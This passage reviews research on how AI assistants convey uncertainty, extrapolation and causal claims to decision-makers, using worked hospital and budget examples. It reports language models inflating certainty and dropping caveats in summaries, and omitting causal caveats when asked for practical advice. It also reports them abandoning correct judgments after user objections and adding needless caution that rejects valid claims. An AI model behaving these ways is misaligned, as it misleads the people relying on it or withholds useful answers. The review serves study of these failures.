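The same pattern appears outside the United States. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printed ranges again helped. The official definitions may be partly responsible. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a later paper for the IPCC, reported that ranges derived from American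 readers' ordinary usage matched about 40% of Australian and British readings, compared with 26% for the official ranges.

Official bodies also disagree on what probability words mean. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* collects scales in which "likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. A language model's answer normally doesn't include a scale defining these words.

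In the budget example, the programme has about a 90% chance of saving money, which is the threshold for the IPCC's "very likely". An officer who reads "very likely to save money" may take that to mean 70%, and so overestimate the risk of a loss threefold. An officer who reads "expected to save $2 million" may assume there is no risk. "About a one-in-ten chance of losing money" is hardly longer than either phrase and avoids both misreadings, though it accounts only for sampling error.

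### Whether a range costs trust

Officials and journalists often leave ranges out because they fear that readers will trust the figure, or its source, less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a short text that gave an estimate alone, with a numerical range, or with a remark that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the remark. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Across the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number slightly but had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

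On the BBC site, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure a little less certain than readers who saw the number alone did, but trusted it about as much. The word "estimated" alone had no measurable effect in any experiment that tested it. Readers considered "an estimated 116,000" no less certain than "116,000". An assistant that writes "the estimated saving is $2 million" therefore probably conveys no uncertainty to most readers.

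Kerr and colleagues found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source. Vague statements that the number was uncertain could lower both.

These results favour interfaces that print ranges, with two qualifications. First, developers should not aim simply to increase trust, since people ought to rely less on an uncertain number, as van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who adjusted an assistant to maximise users' trust would have no reason to include the range. Second, readers may notice a range without taking in its width. When the same researchers halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain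 it was did not change significantly. An officer might react to "from −$1 million to $5 million" much as to "from $1.5 million to $2.5 million", unless the assistant also says that the first includes a possible loss.

A percentage helps most when the reader knows what it is a percentage of. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, Zukerman and Maruf (2024) gave 86 people made-up predictions of heart disease, with explanations written from templates. Participants preferred explanations that stated the uncertainty, and they preferred a track record, such as 180 correct predictions for 200 similar residents, to the statement that "the AI is 90% confident". When a language model writes that statement, it is unclear whether the 90% comes from the underlying model or the language model.

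### What language models change and leave out

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping a quantity or a restriction on who was studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One original abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo and the duration, and added the word "safe".

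Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When simply asked to summarize the abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B included one in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and DeepSeek in 46. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised all three numbers, DeepSeek's to 87. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The evidence for that exception is thin, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet included a broad conclusion in 40 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts, while ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly, included one in 41.

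These counts give a change from "reduced" to "reduces" the same weight as the loss of a dose, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. But the change of tense matters. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate research conclusions, including unqualified ones such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought these applied more widely, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. A manager may read such a sentence as a general law when the scientist who wrote it meant it as shorthand for a limited result.

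A test from 2026 covers later models and measures certainty directly. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had language models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and counted how often the rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original. The judge was another language model, GPT-5.4-mini. On a sample of 240 pairs it agreed with the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator did, although the annotators agreed only weakly with one another. The largest models tested, all since succeeded by newer ones, gave these results:

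| Model | News rewrite: more certain | News rewrite: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Language models can weaken claims as well as exaggerate them. GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims twice as often as it strengthened them. But in radiology, where the sentences describe one patient and a lost "possibly" could affect treatment, all three models leaned towards more certainty. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own radiology paraphrases, the share that were more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. This is a concern for any system in which one agent summarises another's summary.

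Instructions partly helped in Belem and colleagues' study, unlike in Peters and Chin-Yee's. When Belem and colleagues told smaller models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of news rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. The two studies also had conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion. The studies measured different things in different models, so neither result is a safe basis for choosing a setting.

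When Belem and colleagues moved from sentences to summaries of whole abstracts, between 15% and 25% of the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the summary changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. These figures exclude caveats that the summary dropped altogether.

Such omissions can be common even where errors are rare. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything, but the larger models left out more than the smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. "Expected to save $2 million" would also pass a check for invention and distortion, even though it omits the interval. That omission matters most to the budget officer, and neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor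 Belem and colleagues counted how often it happens.

### People drop qualifications too

Human writers also overstate results. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which around 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly when press releases, news and social media reported them to the public. Scientists overstate results in their own abstracts too. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites manual audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Depending on the field, 47–71% of the abstracts contained spin, which is a presentation that misleads readers about how well a treatment works.

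People did better than language models where researchers compared them on the same material. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise medical articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists', which did not differ significantly from the articles. Belem and colleagues applied their judge to published news sentences about the same findings that the models had rewritten. Certainty had changed in 24% of the news sentences, compared with 40–75% of the models' sentences.

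Neither comparison settles what would happen in an office. The specialists were writing for experts, and a university press office with an interest in publicity might well have done worse. The journalists had a different task from the models and may have had information beyond the original sentence. The budget officer's alternative is an in-house analyst, who has less reason than a press office to exaggerate but may also write "expected to save $2 million" if asked for one line.

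*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) had language models rate treatments described in pairs of medical abstracts, one with spin and one without. Spin swayed the models' ratings more than it had swayed those of human experts in an earlier study. A manager who asks an assistant what the research shows may therefore get the model's exaggeration on top of an author's.

Language models may also be removing qualifications from the original papers. *SciZoom* (2026), an analysis of machine-learning papers, found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words stayed about as frequent. This is consistent with researchers letting language models edit out their hedges, but a before-and-after comparison in one field cannot rule out other causes.

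## How explanations hide that a prediction lies outside the data

Even when an assistant reports a prediction with its interval, both may mean little for the case in question. A fitted model is a formula that gives a number for any input. The hospital manager might ask how many readmissions to expect on a ward that makes 30 follow-up calls a week. If no ward has ever made more than 15, the answer is an extrapolation, but it looks like any other prediction.

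### What the interval allows for

Take an invented model, fitted on 25 wards that made between 5 and 15 calls a week, with an average of 10:

readmissions per 100 patients = 28 − 0.6 × calls per week.

It predicts 22 readmissions at 10 calls and 10 readmissions at 30 calls. At 50 calls it predicts −2, which is impossible, but the software will calculate it without an error message. (Confounding could make the slope misleading even at 10 calls. The example leaves that problem aside.)

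The interval around a prediction does get wider further from the data. In a regression with one input, the variance of the prediction for a new case x₀ is

s²[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx],

where s is the typical distance of wards from the line, n is the number of wards, x̄ is their average number of calls and Sxx is the sum of their squared deviations from that average. The 1 reflects the new ward's own scatter around the line, and 1/n reflects uncertainty about the line's height. The last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more as x₀ moves away from the average. To get the half-width of the 95% interval, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, multiplies the square root of this variance by a factor that depends on n. For 25 wards the factor is 2.07. With s = 2 and Sxx = 200:

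- at 10 calls, 2.07 × √(4 × 1.04) ≈ 4.2, so the interval is 17.8 to 26.2
- at 30 calls, 2.07 × √(4 × 3.04) ≈ 7.2, so the interval is 2.8 to 17.2

The wider interval is not an adequate warning, because it only covers doubt about which straight line is correct. Extra calls might stop helping beyond 15 a week, because by then the nurses have reached everyone who answers the phone. In that case a ward making 30 calls should expect about 19 readmissions, which is outside the interval. The hospital's data cannot rule this out, because the straight line and the line that levels off are identical between 5 and 15 calls.

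King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved a general version of this point. If two models g₁ and g₂ agree at a point x* in the middle of the data, and their slopes are never steeper than L₁ and L₂, then

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|.

The largest possible disagreement therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the data. At 30 calls it is (0.6 + 0.6) × 20 = 24 readmissions, and the two lines in the example differ by 9. A better-fitting model does not help, as King and Zeng point out, because there are no data at 30 calls to compare models against. Many mortgage models before 2008 had the same problem when house prices fell, because they were fitted on years of rising prices.

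### Testing whether a case lies inside the data

With one input, a prediction lies outside the data if the input value is below the lowest or above the highest value in the data. With several inputs, a prediction can lie outside the data even when each value is within its range, because no similar combination was recorded. A hospital's records may include many 25-year-olds and many five-week stays, but if only patients over 70 stayed that long, the records contain no evidence about 25-year-olds who do.

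King and Zeng test for this with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. For two inputs, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph. A new case x is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of existing cases, that is, if there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = x.

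Computing the whole hull is impractical beyond eight or nine inputs. But software only has to check whether such weights exist, a standard optimisation problem it can solve in seconds. Since the test uses only the inputs, not the outcome or the fitted model, an interface could run it before answering any question.

King and Zeng applied the test to data that political scientists use to study the effects of democracy. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 would have been outside the hull, because the data contain no autocracies that otherwise resemble Canada. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 would have been inside. They then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, and found that only 28% of these 5,814 hypothetical cases were inside the hull. Researchers had been estimating such effects for decades with little discussion of the problem, although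 they had the data and training to look for it, unlike a manager who reads a one-paragraph explanation.

The test can also miss problems, because a single outlier stretches the hull and a case inside it can still fall in an empty region. King and Zeng therefore also count how much of the data lies near the new case. To measure distance, they take the gap on each input as a share of that input's range and average these shares. When they switched autocracies to partial democracies, 62% of the cases were inside the hull, but on average only about 4% of the data were within a distance of 0.1 of a case.

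With many inputs the test has the opposite fault, because almost every new case falls outside the hull. This happens because, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary. In a d-dimensional ball, the outer tenth of the radius contains 1 − 0.9ᵈ of the volume, which is 19% for two dimensions and 96% for thirty. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem that, when points are spread evenly through a ball, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points. That is roughly 670,000 points for 50 inputs and 11 trillion for 100.

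They found the same pattern in real data. They described a million photographs with numbers taken from inside a neural network, then checked whether new photographs fell inside the hull. With 10 numbers per photograph, 90% did, but with 20 only 26% did, and with 30 only 1%. These were ordinary test photographs of the kind such networks classify well, so a warning for 99% of them would be useless. The hull test suits a regression with eight inputs much better than a model with hundreds of inputs.

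Some extrapolation is justified. King and Zeng (2009) accepted in their reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, that their measures may be too cautious if a model's assumptions are correct. A hospital with good outside evidence that each extra call keeps adding the same benefit could reasonably use the prediction for 30 calls, provided someone knows that the prediction depends on that evidence.

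### When the odd input becomes the reason

A feature attribution does not show that a prediction lies outside the data. In the ward model, the base value is 22 and the 30 calls contribute −0.6 × (30 − 10) = −12, which gives the prediction of 10. A narrator could accurately write: "Predicted readmissions are low, mainly because this ward makes far more follow-up calls than average." That sentence explains the prediction by the unusual number of calls, which is the best reason to doubt it. Checking the arithmetic would not help either, since the base value and SHAP contributions add up to the prediction whether or not the case lies within the data.

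Lukassen and colleagues tested how such narratives affect judgment in five electricity-forecasting experiments. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also served as the judges, making 2,730 judgments in total. The researchers fitted the forecasting model on 140 weeks of consumption and used the following 60 weeks for the tests. Within each comparison, the judges had the same forecasts, inputs, attributions and accuracy figures, so only the narrative differed.

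| Task | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Put the size of the forecast's error in one of four bands | 42% | 39% |
| The same task, with a narrative for the right week or for a different week | 45% | 48% (right week), 46% (different week) |
| Say whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay similar if three inputs changed | 53% | 58% |
| Estimate the error after five solved examples, with or without narratives in the examples | 36% | 40% |
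| Say whether a forecast is reliable, with normal inputs | 95% | 98% |
| Say whether a forecast is reliable, with corrupted inputs | 30% | 15% |

The narratives brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy on any task, but with only 60 weeks of data, the estimates are imprecise. For the solved examples, the odds of a correct answer with narratives could be anywhere from 0.75 to 4.6 times the odds without them, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

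Lukassen and colleagues included narratives for a different week to test whether text raises confidence regardless of its content. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one for a different week. They conclude that the presence of a text matters more than its content.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the averages. The increase with the wrong narrative was not quite statistically significant, and the two judges' results differed. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right narrative but only to 3.71 with the wrong one. GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the right narrative and rose to 4.09 with the wrong one. In the other four experiments, adding a narrative had no significant effect on confidence.

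### Corrupted inputs

For the reliability task, Lukassen and colleagues made a corrupted copy of each of the 60 test weeks. In the cold season, they replaced the household's recent weekly consumption with values of around 50 kilowatt-hours or less, below the recorded minimum of about 64. In the warm season, they used values of up to about 330, compared with a recorded maximum of about 273. They then reran the forecasting model and the attributions on these inputs and had the language models write new narratives.

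Comparing the latest week's consumption with the recorded minimum and maximum would have caught all 60 corrupted cases. The judges did not have those two figures, although they had been told to consider whether the inputs looked normal for the time of year. They called 30% of the corrupted forecasts unreliable when they saw no narrative, but 15% when they saw one.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narratives rationalised the odd inputs. The attributions correctly described how the forecasting model had used false data, and the language model put them into words accurately, producing a plausible reason for a nonsensical forecast. A language model can draw on the fact that households tend to use more electricity in winter, so it could have pointed out the anomaly. It is unclear why the model didn't do so.

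The narrator's instructions may be partly to blame. They required a statement of how much confidence the forecast deserved, but the only accuracy figures they included were averages over all the test weeks. In one example with normal inputs, GPT-4o wrote that readers could "reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, but actual consumption was 33 kilowatt-hours above the forecast. Like the ±4.2 readmissions quoted for a ward that makes 30 calls, a fixed margin leaves out the part of the uncertainty that grows with distance from the data.

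The narratives may simply have made DeepSeek-R1 less likely to call any forecast unreliable, without making it worse at telling corrupted forecasts from normal ones. Most of the drop comes from this judge, which flagged 55% of the corrupted forecasts without a narrative and 29% with one. GPT-4o flagged only 5% without a narrative and 1% with one. But DeepSeek-R1 also flagged fewer of the normal forecasts when they came with a narrative, 3% instead of 10%. Its odds of answering "unreliable" were about 11 times as high for corrupted forecasts as for normal ones without narratives, and about 12 times as high with them.

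So DeepSeek-R1 could still tell corrupted weeks from normal ones about as well as before. The narratives seem to have made it more likely to call any forecast reliable, and it may have been responding to reassuring text in general rather than to a rationalisation of the odd inputs. The experiment didn't pair corrupted inputs with a narrative from a normal week, which might have separated the two explanations. The practical harm is the same either way, since DeepSeek-R1 missed 71% of the bad forecasts instead of 45%.

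The judges' own confidence gave no warning. On corrupted inputs it averaged about 4.0 when they were wrong and 3.5 when they were right.

These results come from one household, one forecasting model and one abrupt kind of corruption, and a gradual drift in the inputs might have a different effect. Both language models are old, and newer ones may well notice a summer week with nearly twice the usual consumption. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be misled even more than their judges were, because fluent writing tends to sway them, but they did not test this.

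### Tests with people

No published experiment appears to have repeated the corrupted-input test with human readers. The closest ones used other kinds of explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a regression model. Some saw only the predicted price, while others also saw the model's coefficients and had instructions that described the model in plain English.

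The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. One invented apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the predicted price was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction. People without the model estimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms more accurately than people who had it, although the model helped with ordinary apartments.

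Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Their other two experiments are consistent with this. Showing the coefficients did no harm when participants made their own estimates before seeing the model. It did harm when they made no prior estimate, but the harm essentially disappeared when a separate message pointed out the unusual combination. Participants saw a list of coefficients rather than a narrative. Such a list at least lets an attentive reader see that the model adds the same amount for every bathroom, which a narrative might not mention.

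People sometimes judge a model's predictions better when the cases are unlike its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, compared how people used a model's predictions on cases similar to its training data and on unfamiliar ones, such as young defendants when the model was trained only on older ones. In two tasks about reoffending, people agreed with wrong predictions less often on the unfamiliar cases. In a third task, guessing someone's profession from a short biography, they agreed with the model's predictions more often on those cases.

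Some participants could also change an input and see how the prediction changed, much as users of a conversational explainer can. This did not make their decisions more accurate, but in the reoffending tasks they were more likely to find the model's help useful.

Readers' trust in a written explanation seems to depend on whether they notice a flaw in it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read step-by-step reasoning, some of it with deliberate errors. Those who missed an error reported nearly as much trust as people gave error-free reasoning, while those who noticed one reported much less. An explanation of an extrapolated prediction may contain no error to notice. The sentence about the ward with 30 calls is accurate, and to recognize the extrapolation a reader would have to know that no ward in the data had made more than 15.

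## How correlations are turned into advice about causes

The assistant's advice to extend the follow-up calls can be wrong even if the hospital has plenty of records of both patients who took a call and patients who did not. Comparing the two groups then requires no extrapolation, but they may differ in other ways. A small invented set of records shows how wrong the advice can be.

### One table, two conclusions

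Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of whom took a call, and staff rated every patient's risk at discharge, before any calls.

| | Took a call | No call |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients who returned | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| High-risk patients who returned | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All patients who returned | 70 of 500 (14%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

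Risk is a confounder here. Within each risk group, calls make no difference to how often patients return, but patients who took a call returned much less often overall because 80% of them were low-risk, compared with 20% of the others.

The uncertainty interval gives no hint of this. The standard error of the 12-point gap is

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 500 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 500) ≈ 0.025,

so the 95% interval is 12 ± 4.9, or about 7 to 17 points. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would turn up about twice in a million samples. The assistant would be right to write that the difference is too large to be chance. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 10.4 and 13.6 points, and the manager would have even more reason to believe it.

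Comparing patients within each risk group and averaging over all patients gives a difference of zero, with an interval from about −6 to 6 points. The two intervals do not overlap, although they come from the same records. A manager who relied on the first would expect calls to the other 500 patients to prevent 60 readmissions, while one who relied on the second would expect them to prevent none, give or take 30. But the second interval is trustworthy only if the risk rating captures every important common cause.

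### Observing and intervening

The two results answer different questions. In the notation that Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, use, P(return | call) is the readmission rate among patients who happened to take a call, and P(return | do(call)) is the rate if somebody made sure that every patient took one. A causal model has an equation for each variable that determines it from its causes. Intervening on calls means replacing their equation with a constant, so that a patient's risk no longer affects whether they get one. For the hospital:

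- observing: P(return | call) = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 14%
- intervening: P(return | do(call)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 20%

Both lines use the same readmission rates, 10% and 30%, but weight them differently. The first uses the mix of low-risk and high-risk patients among those who took a call, and the second uses the mix in the whole hospital. Taking a call is evidence that a patient is low-risk, but calling a patient doesn't make them low-risk. The same calculations for patients without a call give 26% and 20%, so the gap between the two groups disappears under intervention.

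The second formula depends on a causal assumption that nobody can confirm from the table alone. Suppose the rows instead recorded whether patients were taking their medicines a week after discharge, and that staff had chosen at random whom to call and everybody answered. The same numbers would then mean that the calls raised the share of patients taking their medicines from 20% to 80% and cut readmissions from 26% to 14%. The 12-point gap would be the true effect, and adjusting for medicines would wrongly remove it. No calculation on the table's eight numbers can distinguish these two situations, so somebody has to know how the records came about.

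Statisticians call an effect identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it, given the causal assumptions. If nobody had recorded risk at discharge, the effect of the calls would not be identifiable, because rates of 14% and 26% could arise whether the calls help, do nothing or do harm. The correct answer to the manager would then be that these records cannot show whether the calls help, no matter how many patients are included.

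### What an attribution credits to the call

A narrator can easily turn a feature attribution into a sentence that sounds causal, such as the earlier one about a follow-up call lowering a patient's risk. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference. Those associations are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even less often.

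The hospital's figures show how much the credit can vary. For a low-risk patient who took a call, a model with the call as its only input starts from the average risk of 20% and predicts 14%, so the call receives −6 points. A model that also has the risk rating predicts 10% for this patient with or without a call. With two inputs, SHAP needs a rule for what the model would predict if one were unknown, and Sarpong and Commey describe two common ones. One fills in the unknown input from all patients, and the other only from patients who share the known inputs. The two rules agree only when the inputs are independent, and in these records the call and the risk rating are not.

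| Model | How SHAP fills in an unknown input | Prediction | Credit to the call | Credit to low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call only | Either way | 14% | −6 points | – |
| Call and risk | From all patients | 10% | 0 | −10 points |
| Call and risk | From patients with the same known inputs | 10% | −3 points | −7 points |

In the last row, the call gets credit although the model doesn't use it. Knowing only that the patient took a call lowers the expected prediction from 20% to 14%, and SHAP averages that 6-point drop with the zero drop when risk is already known. A narrator working from the first or last row could write that the call lowered this patient's risk, and the sentence would match the attribution if anyone checked.

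The middle row agrees with the true effect, but only because this model happens to include the one confounder. Researchers call this version "interventional", which is confusing because the method changes the model's inputs and doesn't intervene on any patient. A model's predictions can also reflect the effects of past treatment, as when the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

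### Asking for an analysis and asking for advice

Language models can explain confounding when asked, but a manager who wants advice may not ask. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 would raise the problem unprompted. All six scenarios were about organisations that had adopted generative AI. In one, consultants' average report-writing time had fallen by 40%, but other workflow improvements might have been the cause. In another, companies that invested more in AI had also cut more staff. The other four were about investment decisions, a think tank's output, the number of meetings and the speed of management decisions.

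Each scenario had an academic version, which described the finding and asked whether it showed that AI was the cause, and a management version, which asked for practical advice. Every model answered every version ten times, in Japanese, which made 480 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored them on a four-point scale:

- 0: the answer treats the correlation as causal, with no reservation
- 1: it has only a general reservation, such as "please consider carefully"
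- 2: it names a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation
- 3: it refers to a control group, a counterfactual or the effect of an intervention, and describes accurately what the evidence cannot show

Okumura counted a score of 2 or 3 as causal caution. In a second experiment, the models answered the management questions again and then received one more message: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

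| Model | Academic questions | Management questions | Management questions, after the extra message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the caution in the management answers came from the report-writing scenario. Its prompt asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI, and 34 of the 40 answers named a specific alternative explanation. The other five prompts assumed the company would act. One asked how to explain the expected benefits so that an investment committee would approve the plan. Only 1 of the 200 answers to these five prompts contained a specific causal caveat.

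Okumura concludes that requests for practical help suppress a caution the models can express. The effect of the extra message supports this, because the message mentioned no confounder and the models supplied their own.

### What Okumura's comparison can and cannot separate

Most of the management prompts left out the statistical findings. The main text describes the statistical content of the management and academic prompts as identical, but in the appendix only the report-writing scenario repeats its statistic in the management version. The other five management prompts contained no findings. One stated that the company wanted to adopt AI agents and asked, "Where should we start?" The appendix treats the omitted findings as shared background, but every trial was a separate session, so the model had never seen them. It could still have questioned whether AI would bring the expected benefits,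 but it had no correlation to warn about. The academic prompts, by contrast, explicitly asked the model to examine the data from a causal perspective.

The one management prompt that included data was also the only one that asked an open question, so the result of 1 in 200 could reflect the missing data, the presupposed action or both. Okumura also divided the prompts into these types after seeing the answers. A manager who gives an assistant the readmission figures and asks whether to extend the calls is closest to the report-writing scenario, in which 85% of answers contained a specific caveat. If the manager has already decided and wants a paragraph for the board, the other five scenarios are closer.

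The other weaknesses affect how widely the result applies more than the size of the effect. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. To check the scores, Okumura, who had designed the scale, rated 50 answers without seeing the model's scores. The ratings agreed on 90% of the answers and never differed by more than one point. But all 50 were Claude Opus 4.7's answers to management questions, so nobody checked the scoring of the academic answers or of the other models' answers. Scoring errors would still have to be very large to produce gaps of more than 80 percentage points. The published p-values, all below 10⁻²², are less informative than they look, because ten answers to the same prompt are not independent cases, and the evidence amounts to six pairs of prompts on one subject.

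A cap on answer length may also have lowered the figures for the two Claude models by cutting off caveats, since advice often leaves the risks until the end. It cannot account for the overall pattern. According to the appendix, the cap of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) applied only to those two models, and GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed equally large drops without it.

The extra message is practical because it is only one sentence long. Okumura did not compare it with a neutral request to think again, so part of the improvement may come from any second attempt. An example in *CausalT5k* (2026), a collection of causal reasoning problems, suggests that the causal wording matters. In it, somebody assessing a training programme points out regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more typical ones. All six language models tested agreed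 that this settled whether the programme had worked, although without a control group it is only a possible explanation. Prompting the models again about only the answer did not help, but critiquing the causal step corrected between 50% and 83% of them.

The advice may also stay the same even when a second prompt produces a caveat. Okumura's scale records whether an answer names an alternative explanation, not whether that explanation is plausible or whether the recommendation changes. And a manager will only think to ask about a causal problem if they already suspect one.

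### Needless caution

A model that attached a warning about confounding to every answer would get a perfect score on Okumura's scale, because none of the scenarios contained good causal evidence. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) used 454 short cases that included both valid and flawed claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims about associations. GPT-5.2 answered 92% of the questions about what would have happened otherwise by saying that the answer depended on further conditions. An assistant this cautious would be little use to a manager with results from a randomised trial, and its warnings would soon become easy to ignore.

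In Chang's tests, models that had correctly rejected a flawed causal claim often endorsed it after the user objected. In some cases, a model identified the confounder in its reasoning but still accepted the claim in its final answer. A check that compared the final answer with the model's own reasoning, without access to the correct answers, reduced both needless caution and giving in to pressure. It did not help GPT-3.5, which could not produce a coherent causal analysis.

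### Causal judgment with data

Okumura's and Chang's tests used short texts, but an agent that works for a hospital has a dataset. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave simulated datasets to ten language models, from Gemma 2 9B to o4-mini. Some datasets resembled the hospital's records but were more misleading, because a drug appeared to help patients overall although it harmed both the young and the old. The easiest version of each question named the confounder, and the hardest asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. The model with the best overall score was o4-mini. When allowed to write code, it got 57% of the available points on the easiest versions and 33% on the hardest. GPT-4o graded the answers, and on a sample of 150, its grades differed from those of three doctoral students in statistics by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

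Managers usually ask the hardest version of the question because they don't know which confounder to name. Their wording may matter too. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a drink beneficial when it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was named "UltraSugar", regardless of the data. The term "follow-up call" also suggests a benefit. All these models are old, and results from later tests are more mixed.

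*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses 174 questions, with their datasets, from published political science and textbooks. It compares GPT-5.3's research designs with reference answers using fixed rules. The model chose the right broad strategy for 81% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 38%. In 42 of the 108 failures, it left out a necessary control, as the hospital assistant did.

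The 38% is a strict measure. In 44 of the failures the faults included a wrong label for the estimand, and 83% of all the estimates fell within the reference answer's uncertainty interval. A more serious error occurred in 24 questions about home visits to young children, all from one textbook example. GPT-5.3 described the study as a randomised trial, although the documentation did not say so and listed 25 background characteristics that the analysis needed to account for. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. If an assistant tells a manager that an observational comparison was a randomised trial, the manager loses the best reason to ask about confounding, even if the estimate is close.

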